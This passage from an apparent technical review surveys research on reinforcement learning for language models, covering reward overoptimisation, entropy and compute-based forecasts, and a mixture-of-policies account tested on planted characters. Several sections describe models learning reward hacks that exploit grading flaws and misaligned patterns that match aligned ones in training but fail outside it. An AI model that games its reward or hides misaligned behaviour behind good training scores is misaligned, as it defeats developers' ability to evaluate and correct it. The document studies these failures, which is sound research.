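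The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the first row of the table, only one response in a billion initially exceeded the threshold, so an ordinary run would probably never sample one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which could allow true utility to rise. They are more worried about runs that hold KL divergence at a fixed target. Once a policy gets most of its reward from rare, extreme errors, it can gain more by making those errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

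To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they examined one based on Pythia 1.4B and another, Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, a far smaller gain per nat than in the heavy-tailed rows. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and two reward models are a small sample.

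Later results are consistent with this account but don't settle it. Aouad and colleagues tested a model that assumes normally distributed rewards, and it described their 70-billion-parameter gold model well. They also cite work by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in which an agent that optimises over a large enough space of outcomes is very likely to end in catastrophe. As a remedy, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches instead of changes in its actions. Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence has the same weakness when it is used to measure changes in situations. A bounded reward rules out the problem, and the right-or-wrong rewards that developers use for mathematics and code are bounded.

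### Entropy as a forecast of the ceiling

With right-or-wrong rewards, researchers mostly want to forecast how far accuracy will rise. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, base their forecast on entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π_i log π_i.

An agent that goes each way at a fork half of the time has an entropy of 0.69, one that goes right nine times in ten has 0.33, and one that always goes right has 0. For language models, H is an average over the choices of each next token, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) sets out. In runs that did nothing to control entropy, Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R followed

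R = −a exp(H) + b,

with new constants a and b. When entropy runs out, R equals b − a, which they treat as a predictable ceiling on the run.

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the full run, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and accuracy had risen by 76 per cent of its eventual gain. The formula implies that these two figures should be close if entropy is low, because exp(H) is then nearly 1 + H and accuracy is almost linear in entropy.

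The softmax formula shows why entropy usually falls. If a training step changes the scores by small amounts Δz, entropy changes by approximately

ΔH = −Cov(log π, Δz),

where the covariance weights each option by its current probability. If the options whose scores rise are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. At the fork, rewarding a direction that the agent already takes nine times in ten reduces its entropy, while rewarding the other direction raises entropy until the choice is even and reduces it after that. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

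The relation describes runs of the kind the team studied, and the ceiling moves when developers change the method. The team also tried limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to using this method in an open-source training library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) likewise found that policies trained to keep their entropy performed better at the end of training and remained easier to train in new environments.

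Entropy can also fail to predict the difference between two runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses. Entropy fell along almost the same path in both, yet the run with larger batches did much better on later tests at every stage. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that entropy varied with clipping, the limit many algorithms place on the size of an update, although the estimate of entropy change from Cui and colleagues implied constant entropy in that setting. It also notes that other researchers improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy, so it is unclear whether low entropy limits performance or merely coincides with a limit.

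Part of the trouble may be that token entropy is the wrong quantity to measure. Rearranging the formula from Cui and colleagues gives log(b − R) = log a + H, a straight line with a slope of 1. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar line for a reward-tilted policy that chooses among whole strategies for solving a problem, but there H is the entropy over strategies. The slope is 1/κ, where κ describes how strategies crowd near the best reward, and simulations matched the predicted slopes to within 2.6 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27, so a forecast based on token entropy would have got the direction of change wrong.

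### Reward as a function of computing power

Khatri and colleagues leave entropy out and predict accuracy from computing power. Their formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is computing power in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour), R₀ is the initial accuracy and A is the ceiling. The run has made half of its possible gain when C equals C_mid, and B sets how steeply it rises. Plotted against the logarithm of C, the curve is a sigmoid, an S shape that flattens at both ends.

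The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for its largest run. In that run, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. They fitted the curve to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then compared it with the rest of the run. This fit predicted an accuracy ceiling of 0.645, while a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference of 0.01 is within the 0.02 margin they estimated by repeating a smaller run three times.

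This is a good result, but the second half of the run was not hard to forecast. The fitted sigmoid (C_mid = 10,909, B = 1.70) puts the model at 93 per cent of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. That is a rise in accuracy of at most 0.03, not much more than the margin of error. The choice of formula still made a large difference. A power law of the kind researchers use for pre-training, fitted to the same range, put the accuracy ceiling at 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74 and left the sigmoid's at 0.645.

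The forecasts also apply only to training recipes that stay stable, and the curve doesn't predict when a recipe will fail. A standard GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses exceeded the length limit. The ceiling can change even for the same model. In one comparison, calculating the final layer's scores with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

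A good fit may not show which formula is right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of C. The two are nearly identical over a short range. If B is 1.7, a line tangent to the sigmoid at C_mid stays within one percentage point of it from two-thirds of C_mid to one and a half times C_mid. At four times C_mid, however, the sigmoid has reached 91 per cent of the possible gain and the line 109 per cent. Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs and continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Cheng and colleagues also prove that both formulas approximate an idealised training process over a limited range,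 which helps to explain why each can fit well and then fail.

### More training is a different test from new tasks

These studies extrapolated different quantities, and most of them kept the tasks the same.

| Study | What increased | Range used for the fit | Range tested | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Samples in best-of-n | Up to 1,000 | Up to 60,000 | Similar prompts |
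| Khatri and colleagues | GPU-hours | 1,500 to 50,000 | Up to 100,000 | Held-out problems from the training collection |
| Cheng and colleagues | Training steps | Up to 200 | Up to 350 | Mathematics, coding and planning |

Khatri and colleagues deliberately used held-out problems from the training collection, as is usual for such curves, and left generalisation to other tasks largely open. Accuracy on the held-out problems tended to rise together with scores on separate benchmarks. But in runs with small batches, benchmark scores stalled early while accuracy on the held-out problems kept improving, so a developer watching only the fitted curve would have missed the stall.

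Cheng and colleagues tested the curves on other domains. Extrapolations were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning. Success in training was also a poor guide to whether a model would improve or get worse on other tasks. When they trained one Qwen model and one Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

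The results depend on the measure as well as the task. On mathematics, pass@1 (single-attempt accuracy) usually rose while pass@1024 fell, as in earlier studies. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, mathematics training raised both, pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. A curve of pass@1 alone would not have shown this difference.

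To explain such differences, Cheng and colleagues model a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. They assume the network represents prompts by fixed features, and that a change in strategy on a training prompt carries over to a new prompt according to how much their features overlap. Suppose training multiplies the odds of algebra over exhaustive search by 9 on a training prompt. On a new prompt with an overlap of 0.5, it multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, or 3. If the model used each strategy half of the time on the new prompt before training, it uses search a quarter of the time afterwards. It then does better if the prompt requires algebra and worse if only search will work, although the training run and its curve are the same in both cases.

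## A mixture of fixed policies reweighted by reward

The reward-tilted formula handles each prompt separately, so it makes no prediction about prompts outside training. One way to fill this gap is to assume that a network contains several complete ways of behaving, each covering every prompt, and that training only changes how often the network uses each of them. Barzdukas and colleagues write this as a mixture policy:

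π_w(y|x) = Σ w_i π_i(y|x).

The component policies π_i are fixed. The weights w_i are a softmax of scores η_i, and training adjusts only those scores.

The model makes predictions beyond training because the weights are the same on every prompt. Suppose one component answers science questions and refuses history questions, while another does the reverse. Training on science alone shifts weight to the first component, so the mixture refuses more history questions, even though training included no history questions and the mixture still contains the knowledge needed to answer them.

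### How the weights change

Let r_i be the average reward that component i earns on the training prompts. The expected reward of the mixture is J = Σ w_i r_i. Raising η_i slightly raises w_i in proportion to w_i(1 − w_i) and lowers every other weight w_j in proportion to w_i w_j. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂η_i = w_i (r_i − J).

This is the policy-gradient formula for a single prompt, with components in place of responses. The difference r_i − J is component i's advantage, so each component's score changes by its weight times its advantage.

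Take three components, A, B and C, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 1. The expected reward is 0.3, and a step of size 1 moves the scores by

- A: 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.21
- B: 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14
- C: 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07

B and C have the same advantage, but B's score rises twice as fast because B has twice the weight. After the step the weights are 0.63, 0.25 and 0.12, and the ratio of B to C has grown from 2 to 2.15.

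### What happens in the long run

The growth in this ratio continues for as long as training does. Geodesic Research, a group that studies how a language model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, gave a short proof in a July 2026 post. It treats training as a smooth process instead of a series of steps. The log of w_B/w_C is η_B − η_C, which rises at the rate

(w_B − w_C)(1 − J).

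Both factors are positive because B starts with more weight than C and J stays below 1 as long as A has any weight. The ratio therefore rises, which keeps w_B above w_C, so the ratio continues to rise. Barzdukas and colleagues call this amplification.

They also prove that inferior components vanish. Their proof uses v_i = exp(−η_i), which is large when a component is rare, so that w_B/w_A = v_A/v_B. Writing Z for the sum of exp(η_j) over all components, the update becomes

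rate of change of v_i = −(r_i − J)/Z.

The gap v_A − v_B then grows at the rate (r_B − r_A)/Z. When all the inferior components earn the same reward, as in the example, their scores only fall, so exp(η) for each of the best components can rise no faster than a constant rate. Z therefore grows at most linearly with time t, and 1/Z shrinks no faster than 1/t. Because the running total of 1/t has no upper limit, the gap grows without limit. Since v_B never rises, v_A must also grow without limit, and A's weight must shrink to zero. Barzdukas and colleagues cover the general case, in which a middling component may gain weight before losing it. They note that this half of their theorem also follows from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), which proves that the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

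Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether C keeps some share of the weight in the end, but a further step shows that it doesn't. The three updates always add up to zero, so the sum of the scores and the product of the v's stay constant. As v_A grows without limit, v_B or v_C must therefore approach zero. B and C earn the same reward, so v_C − v_B never changes, and v_C can't fall below that gap. So v_B must approach zero, which means B ends up with all the weight.

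These two constants also determine the example's whole path. In the table, one unit of time corresponds to a step of size 1, applied continuously.

| Time | A | B | C | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 6 |
| 39 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 11 |
| 750 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 51 |

C earns full reward throughout and its score never falls, but its weight peaks at about 0.17 and then declines because B's score rises faster. Most of the practical damage to C happens early. The final collapse takes far longer than most of the gain in accuracy does.

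The amplification result, which Barzdukas and colleagues believe is new, closely resembles one that Rad, Filom and colleagues had already published in *Rate or Fate?* in January 2026. That paper models GRPO as a competition among "modes", or recurring ways of solving a problem, and concludes that the correct mode with the highest initial probability wins. GRPO divides each update by the spread of rewards in the group. With right-or-wrong rewards, this changes how fast the weights move but not the path they follow.

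### Two idealisations that disagree

The reward-tilted policy keeps B and C at 2 to 1, whatever the value of β. So does training by natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far it moves the probabilities instead of the scores. As Barzdukas and colleagues explain, this cancels the factor w_i, and each score simply rises at the rate r_i. After time t the weights are

w_i(t) ∝ w_i(0) exp(r_i t),

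which is the reward-tilted formula with β = 1/t.

In evolutionary theory, the natural-gradient rule is the replicator equation, in which a type spreads in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. The ordinary gradient gives common components an extra advantage, because a policy learns about a component only when it uses it. A natural gradient compensates by taking larger steps on rare components. Ordinary training of a language model doesn't compensate in this way, so it probably amplifies common components. But real updates change millions of shared parameters, and neither formula describes how those changes affect the weights of whole behaviours.

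A KL penalty makes the two idealisations disagree less. Under this penalty, the ordinary gradient should first raise the ratio above 2 to 1, then bring it back down if training lasts long enough to reach the optimum. The idealisations therefore differ most for runs that have little or no penalty, or that stop early.

To decide between the ordinary-gradient and natural-gradient predictions, researchers could fine-tune a language model to contain an inferior component and two equally good ones, with the good ones initially weighted 2 to 1, and then train it without a KL penalty. When the inferior component's weight has fallen to 2 per cent, the ratio between the good components should be about 11 to 1 under the ordinary gradient and 2 to 1 under the natural gradient. Other runs should start at 1 to 2, in case one component is easier to reinforce. The experiment would also need many random seeds,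 because sampling alone will push the ratio up in some runs and down in others.

The existing evidence leans towards amplification. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, trained two models on mathematics problems without a KL penalty and clustered sampled answers by text similarity. GRPO reduced the average number of distinct correct clusters from 2.35 to 1.97 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.36 to 1.45 in a 14-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, the chance that two correct answers came from the same cluster rose from 0.47 to 0.81. If GRPO had kept the proportions among correct answers, that chance would have stayed about the same. However, clusters of similar text are not fixed components, so a model that changed its writing style on every problem could produce the same result.

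Barzdukas and colleagues' own work contains another hint that the ratio between components can change during training. They fine-tuned a model on three components in the proportions 80, 15 and 5, then trained it on questions that both of the rarer components answered. If the ratio between these two had stayed at 3 to 1, the more common one could not have exceeded 75 per cent, but it reached 81. The margin is small, and the model may not have started at exactly 3 to 1.

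### How chance locks in a behaviour

Geodesic Research suspects that long reinforcement-learning runs may be the most critical source of misalignment, and wants to give models good tendencies before this training that will survive it. It built three toy models, all based on the same softmax update, to show why the starting point could matter.

In the first toy model, two actions earn the same high reward and a third earns less. With the exact gradient, the good action that starts out more likely comes to dominate. Real training estimates the gradient from a small group of samples, so Geodesic also simulated runs with estimated gradients, starting with the two good actions equally likely. These runs ended with very different policies.

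This happens because the update uses each policy's share of the samples in place of its weight. Suppose B and C both start with a weight of 0.15, and a group of eight responses includes two from B and none from C. The group's average reward is 0.25, so B's score rises by 2/8 × 0.75, or 0.19, and C's doesn't change. B is now 21 per cent more likely than C, which also makes it more likely to appear in the next group, so an early chance difference can grow into a lasting preference.

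Geodesic found that runs varied less from one another when groups were larger and steps were smaller. Rad and colleagues compare the effect to genetic drift, the random changes in gene frequency in a small population. They calculate that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the number of samples would halve them. Because of these fluctuations, even a forecaster who knows the starting weights exactly may only be able to give a probability for each outcome.

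### Imperfect rewards and a slow takeover

The mixture model also covers grading mistakes, since a component's weight depends only on the average reward it actually receives. Suppose a checker passes 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The average rewards for right and wrong answers become 0.8 and 0.3, so the gap between them is 0.5 instead of 1. Every update is half as large, and the weights take twice as long to follow the same path. Rad and colleagues therefore predict that such errors slow learning without changing its result, unless the checker passes wrong answers more often than right ones. In that case, they predict that the model gets worse. They added artificial errors while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell as predicted. The prediction depends on the checker being equally likely to pass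 any wrong answer.

In Geodesic's second toy example, a grading error favours one strategy. A model can attempt a task faithfully, which works on 80 per cent of tasks and so earns an average reward of 0.8. It can also exploit the flaw in the grading (a reward hack), which always earns 1, or it can fail. If the faithful strategy and the hack start out equally likely, the model learns the hack, but if the hack starts out rare enough, the model first learns to be faithful.

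For instance, let failure start with weight 0.80, the faithful strategy with 0.18 and the hack with 0.02. The average reward is 0.164, so the faithful score rises by 0.18 × 0.636 = 0.11 and the hack's by 0.02 × 0.836 = 0.017. The hack's score rises less, despite its larger advantage, because its weight is much smaller. Once failures are rare, the average reward approaches 0.8. The faithful strategy's advantage is then almost zero, while the hack's is still about 0.2. The theorem on inferior components guarantees that the hack eventually dominates.

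How long a hack takes to reach half of behaviour depends on which idealisation is right. A hack that starts at 0.1 per cent takes about nine times as long as one that starts at 1 per cent under the ordinary gradient, but only one and a half times as long under the natural gradient. Making a hack rare before training is therefore a strong defence only under the ordinary gradient. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes tasks on which softmax policy gradient is certain to find the best policy but can take exponentially long, because it makes little progress while the best action has a probability close to zero.

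Sampling makes the defence less dependable. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points that led to the faithful strategy under the exact gradient led to the hack in some sampled runs, because the hack happened to be sampled early in those runs.

### Same training curve, different behaviour

Geodesic's third toy model replaces actions with "latent cognitive patterns", meaning motives or ways of thinking that the reward doesn't directly measure. An ineffective pattern usually fails at the task, while an aligned pattern usually succeeds, both in training and outside it. A misaligned pattern succeeds exactly as often as the aligned one in training but behaves differently elsewhere. Each pattern is a component policy with an average training reward, so the weights change just as they did for A, B and C.

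Suppose the ineffective pattern succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the aligned pattern 90 per cent, both in training and outside it. The misaligned pattern succeeds 90 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent outside it. The ineffective pattern starts with a weight of 0.80 in each of two runs. In the first run, the aligned pattern starts at 0.15 and the misaligned one at 0.05, and these two weights are swapped in the second. The table gives success rates when the ineffective pattern's weight has fallen to 0.05.

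| Likelier pattern at the start | Success in training | Success outside training, ordinary gradient | Success outside training, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 86% | 82% | 67% |
| Misaligned | 86% | 14% | 29% |

The two runs have identical training curves throughout. The aligned and misaligned patterns take the same actions in training with the same probabilities, so swapping their weights changes neither the expected reward nor the expected updates. Outside training the patterns act differently, so the success rate depends on how the weight is split between them. Amplification widens the gap in success rate between the runs by shifting most of the weight to whichever pattern started with more of it.

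Geodesic describes its training curves as indistinguishable whatever the initial split, which is slightly too strong. Under the ordinary gradient, reward rises fastest when one successful pattern holds most of the successful weight. With an even split, it rises more slowly, but always at least three-quarters as fast at the same success rate. In principle, a very precise training curve could show that one pattern was gaining a larger share of that weight, but not whether it was the aligned one.

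### What the model assumes

All these results assume that the components are fixed. If training also improved component C, C would earn more reward than B and could overtake it. A mixture of fixed policies also never produces a behaviour that no component contains, however much reward that behaviour would earn. A real network can learn new behaviours and blend old ones.

The results also require softmax weights. The natural gradient already shows that amplification depends on how an update changes the weights. Under the exact gradient, a softmax policy cannot settle permanently on an inferior solution, and Geodesic asks whether some other form of policy could.

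Finally, Geodesic's toy models have only one task. With several tasks in training, two components that tie on one task may differ on another, which would break the tie. A network may also learn to use one component on some prompts and another on the rest. In the science and history example, a network with separate weights for each subject could become better at science without refusing more history questions. The mixture model's strongest prediction, that training on some prompts changes behaviour on all of them, depends on all prompts sharing the same weights.

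Geodesic says its toy models "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave this way, and offers them as aids to intuition. It also proposes teaching a real model a habit that does not affect the reward, such as calling software bugs goblins in its reasoning, varying how often the habit appears before reinforcement learning, and measuring how often it appears afterwards. If responses with and without the habit are equally good, then under amplification a habit present in 60 per cent of correct responses should spread and one present in 40 per cent should fade. Under the natural gradient, both should stay roughly where they started.

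## Language models trained to contain known policies

Researchers specify a toy model's components directly. Barzdukas and colleagues instead trained components into real language models by fine-tuning each model on transcripts from several scripted characters. They then applied reinforcement learning to test whether it would select among the characters, as the mixture model predicts. Because they had decided how every character behaves on every kind of prompt, they knew how selecting each one should affect behaviour outside training.

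### Alice and Bob

The simplest version has two characters, Alice and Bob. Each prompt is a multiple-choice school science question from the ARC-Easy dataset, preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the reverse. Both give their name first, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [C]", and refuse by putting a 0 in the brackets. The same questions appear under both labels, so neither label marks a harder task.

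The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, on 1,500 transcripts, one for each combination of 375 questions, two characters and two labels. Afterwards, the model gave each character's name with a probability of about 0.5. When the researchers wrote "I am Alice" for it, the model answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and it did the reverse when they wrote "I am Bob".

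For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 480 prompts, all labelled A. A correct answer earned a reward, whatever name the model used. Across five runs, the model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model came to call itself Bob, and its accuracy on A fell to 0. The original Gemma model scored 0.65 on these questions, close to 0.63, so the trained model had kept its science knowledge.

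### Why accuracy did not double

In the mixture model, accuracy on A is the probability of Alice multiplied by Alice's accuracy, because Bob always refuses on A. If the probability of Alice goes from 0.5 to 1 and her accuracy stays the same, accuracy on A should double. It rose by little more than half, from 0.40 to 0.63. To double to 0.63, it would have had to start at about 0.32.

Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the gap to the temperature at which they sampled answers. A language model divides its scores by the temperature before applying the softmax. A name with probability 0.52 appears 52 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but every time at temperature 0, because the model then always picks the most likely option. The researchers read the names' probabilities directly from the model but measured accuracy at temperature 0, which turned slight preferences into certainties. In preliminary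 runs at temperature 1, accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60.

If Alice's accuracy was already 0.63 before reinforcement learning, a score of 0.40 on A prompts means that the model picked her on about 64 per cent of them. The score of 0.40 on B prompts means that it picked Bob on about 64 per cent of those. The fine-tuned model therefore slightly favoured whichever character would answer, so it only approximated a true mixture, which has the same weights on every prompt.

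### Twenty characters and four calendar years

The larger version has six labels, A to F, and twenty characters, one for each way of choosing three labels out of six. The character ADF, for instance, answers prompts labelled A, D or F and refuses the rest. After fine-tuning on 13,506 transcripts, the model spread its probability widely over the twenty characters. The researchers then trained it on 4,800 prompts labelled A, D or F. The probability of ADF rose to nearly 1, accuracy on its three labels reached about 60 per cent, and accuracy on B, C and E fell to 0.

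Reinforcement learning found ADF, the only character that answered all three training labels, even though ADF started with a weight of about one in twenty and nine other characters each answered two of the labels, earning two-thirds as much reward.

The mixture model also predicts the effects of training on fewer labels. Suppose all twenty characters start out equally likely and the researchers train on A alone. Ten characters answer on A and tie for the highest reward, and four of those ten answer on any other given label. The chance that the language model attempts a question labelled B should then fall from 50 to 40 per cent, averaged over runs. Training on A and D leaves four characters tied, only one of which answers on B, so the chance falls to 25 per cent. With A, D and F it falls to 0. Each character answers on exactly three labels, so training that raises the chance of an answer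 on some labels must lower it on others. An experiment that varied the number of training labels would test the mixture model more severely than one in which a single character earns the highest reward.

In the calendar version, prompts begin with a year from 2024 to 2027. Three characters, called Cutoff-2024, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026, answer questions up to their own year and refuse later ones. Fine-tuning on mostly older behaviour gave Cutoff-2024 a share of 78 per cent. Training on questions from 2025 raised Cutoff-2025's share to 81 per cent, and further training on questions from 2026 raised Cutoff-2026's share to 96 per cent. Accuracy on 2027 questions was 0 throughout.

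This version concerns a proposed safeguard called online training, in which developers frequently retrain a model on its most recent real tasks. In the experiment, each round corrected the model's behaviour for the year it covered but had no effect on 2027. No character answers questions from 2027, so this result follows from the design as long as the characters stay fixed. Reinforcement learning could have changed them by teaching Cutoff-2026 to answer questions from 2027, but the refusals remained after two rounds.

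### Checks on the result

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the two-character experiment with other base models and changed one feature of the design at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Task used in training | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original design | 40.0 → 63.0 | 40.4 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 → 79.1 | 38.5 → 0 |
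| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 → 65.0 | 34.5 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4 → 91.8 | 44.3 → 0 |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Reading and science questions, no labels | 17.2 → 34.3 | 36.5 → 0 |
| Reasoning language in place of names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

The three other base models come very close to the predicted doubling, even at temperature 0. This supports the explanation that Gemma 3 1B fell short because of slight imbalances in that mixture.

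The unhelpful character can easily do badly by refusing, so in one version it instead gives the letter after the correct one, with A following D. It has to know the right answer to do this reliably. If it is wrong about the answer a third of the time, the next letter will sometimes be correct by accident, which accounts for its 15 per cent accuracy. The mixture model no longer predicts a doubling, because both characters score above zero on both labels. It predicts a starting accuracy of 40 per cent, halfway between 65 and 15, which matches the observed value.

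Another version drops the artificial labels. Alice answers science questions from ARC-Easy and refuses reading-comprehension questions from RACE-Middle, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, Alice scored 72.9 per cent on the science questions and Bob scored 34.3 per cent on the reading questions. The whole model scored half as much on each set, 36.5 and 17.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the reading questions then raised the model's accuracy on them to 34.3 per cent, the same as Bob's earlier score. It selected Bob without improving his accuracy, which was only 9.3 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Even without the labels, the model could still tell the two tasks apart by their content.

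In the last version the characters have no names. One reasons in English, answers on A prompts and refuses on B prompts. The other reasons in Chinese, refuses on A and answers on B. The researchers rewarded only the final answer, on B prompts, yet the share of Chinese reasoning rose from 42 to 97 per cent on B and from 40 to 95 per cent on A. They had also measured each character's accuracy after fine-tuning. The Chinese-reasoning character was right 88 per cent of the time on B, so if the characters stayed fixed, the model should have scored 37 per cent there before reinforcement learning and 85 per cent after it. It scored 38 and 87. On A, the English-reasoning character was right 90 per cent of the time, so the model should have scored 54 per cent before and about 5 per cent after. It scored 55 and 11. With only three runs and a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between 5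 and 11 could be chance.

The pattern was weakest in this version and in the one with wrong answers, where the model kept some accuracy on the other task. For the language version, the researchers had to try several ways of producing the Chinese reasoning before fine-tuning gave a reliable mixture, and they settled on having the model translate its own English reasoning. They also had difficulty combining several of these changes in one experiment. Reinforcement learning does reliably select a character once a clean mixture exists.

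### What fine-tuning put there

The researchers planted what each character does under each label, including Alice's refusals on B, but not the link between training on A and behaviour on B. A network could have earned the same reward by learning to be Alice on A while leaving its choice of name on B unchanged. In these models, however, the preference for Alice spread to prompts not used in that training. This spread is an assumption of the mixture model, and the experiments confirm it for planted characters.

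Reinforcement learning could also have taught Bob to answer on A, which would have left B unharmed. It probably didn't because Bob almost never answered on A, so policy-gradient training had hardly any such answers to reward. By contrast, every response was equally likely to start with either name. If Bob had still answered one in five A questions after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning might have taught Bob to answer more of them as well as favouring Alice, and the damage to B might have been smaller.

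The study therefore shows that selection among fixed policies is enough to produce this failure, but not that ordinary language models contain such policies. Barzdukas and colleagues call their models existence proofs, and an earlier version of the work, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, says that the construction may not closely resemble natural failures. The result still has some value because the failure is worse than in earlier experiments with planted "sleeper agents", where a hidden behaviour survived later training that never triggered it. Training on A makes a model that had answered some B questions refuse them all.

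The model commits to a character in the first few words of its response, and everything after that depends on the commitment, so reinforcement learning can change the whole response by changing one early choice. This artificial feature matters more than the characters' names. The language version removes the names but keeps the feature, since the first words of the reasoning determine its language. An ordinary model may have no single choice that controls its whole response, or may have many that work separately on different tasks.

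The method used to train a behaviour into a model can also affect how easily it is detected. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that people can study it. These had harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a preference for Italian food. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity. One tool, a second language model trained to describe such activity in words, identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly and 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned the same quirk by imitating another model's responses. Models that behave alike can therefore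 differ a good deal internally, and further training might affect them differently.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that testing for the behaviour would not detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compare two models that both showed a planted belief about cakes 71 per cent of the time. One held a normal conversation, while the other repeated itself. They recommend checking that a planted model keeps its general abilities and still resembles the original in its reasoning and internal activity. The Alice and Bob model passed one such check by keeping its accuracy on science questions, but a model can do that and still be poor at conversation.

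### Looking for components that nobody planted

To show that an ordinary model works this way, researchers would first need to intervene on the supposed cause. In the planted models, they can do this by writing the character's name. Barzdukas and colleagues did so after fine-tuning, and the same test after reinforcement learning would show whether the model can still answer as Bob on B when given his name. In an ordinary model, researchers would have to find whatever internal state plays the same role as the name. Changing that state should change behaviour on many kinds of prompt at once, and holding it constant during reinforcement learning should prevent the failure. Without the second result, the state might accompany the failure without causing it.

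Repeated training runs would also be needed, but they are only a partial safeguard. Szablewski and colleagues found that reordering the training data barely affected their results for the cake-baking quirk, whereas changing the training method, data source or base model often affected them a lot. Five runs of the same training setup may therefore agree because they share a peculiarity of that setup.

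The effect was as strong in a model with 27 billion parameters as in one with a billion, but the researchers had planted the same characters in both. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of open datasets, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models consistently converged on one dominant kind of output, amplifying a pattern from their original training data. Models of different sizes converged on different kinds, even when they had learned from the same mixture. An experiment on a small model could therefore show that selection happens but lead to a wrong prediction of what a larger model will select.

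This evidence comes closest to a test without planted characters, although the researchers chose the datasets. It supports the claim that reinforcement learning selects among patterns already present, but gives less support to the claim that this selection does harm elsewhere, because training on easier questions sometimes improved performance on harder ones.

Causes are hard to identify in a model that nobody designed, as a dispute over random rewards shows. In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics even when the rewards in training were random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones. The mixture model cannot explain this through its reward term. If rewards are random, every component receives the same average reward,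 so no component has an advantage and the expected change in every weight is zero. Sampling noise would shift the weights in individual runs, but it would be as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it.

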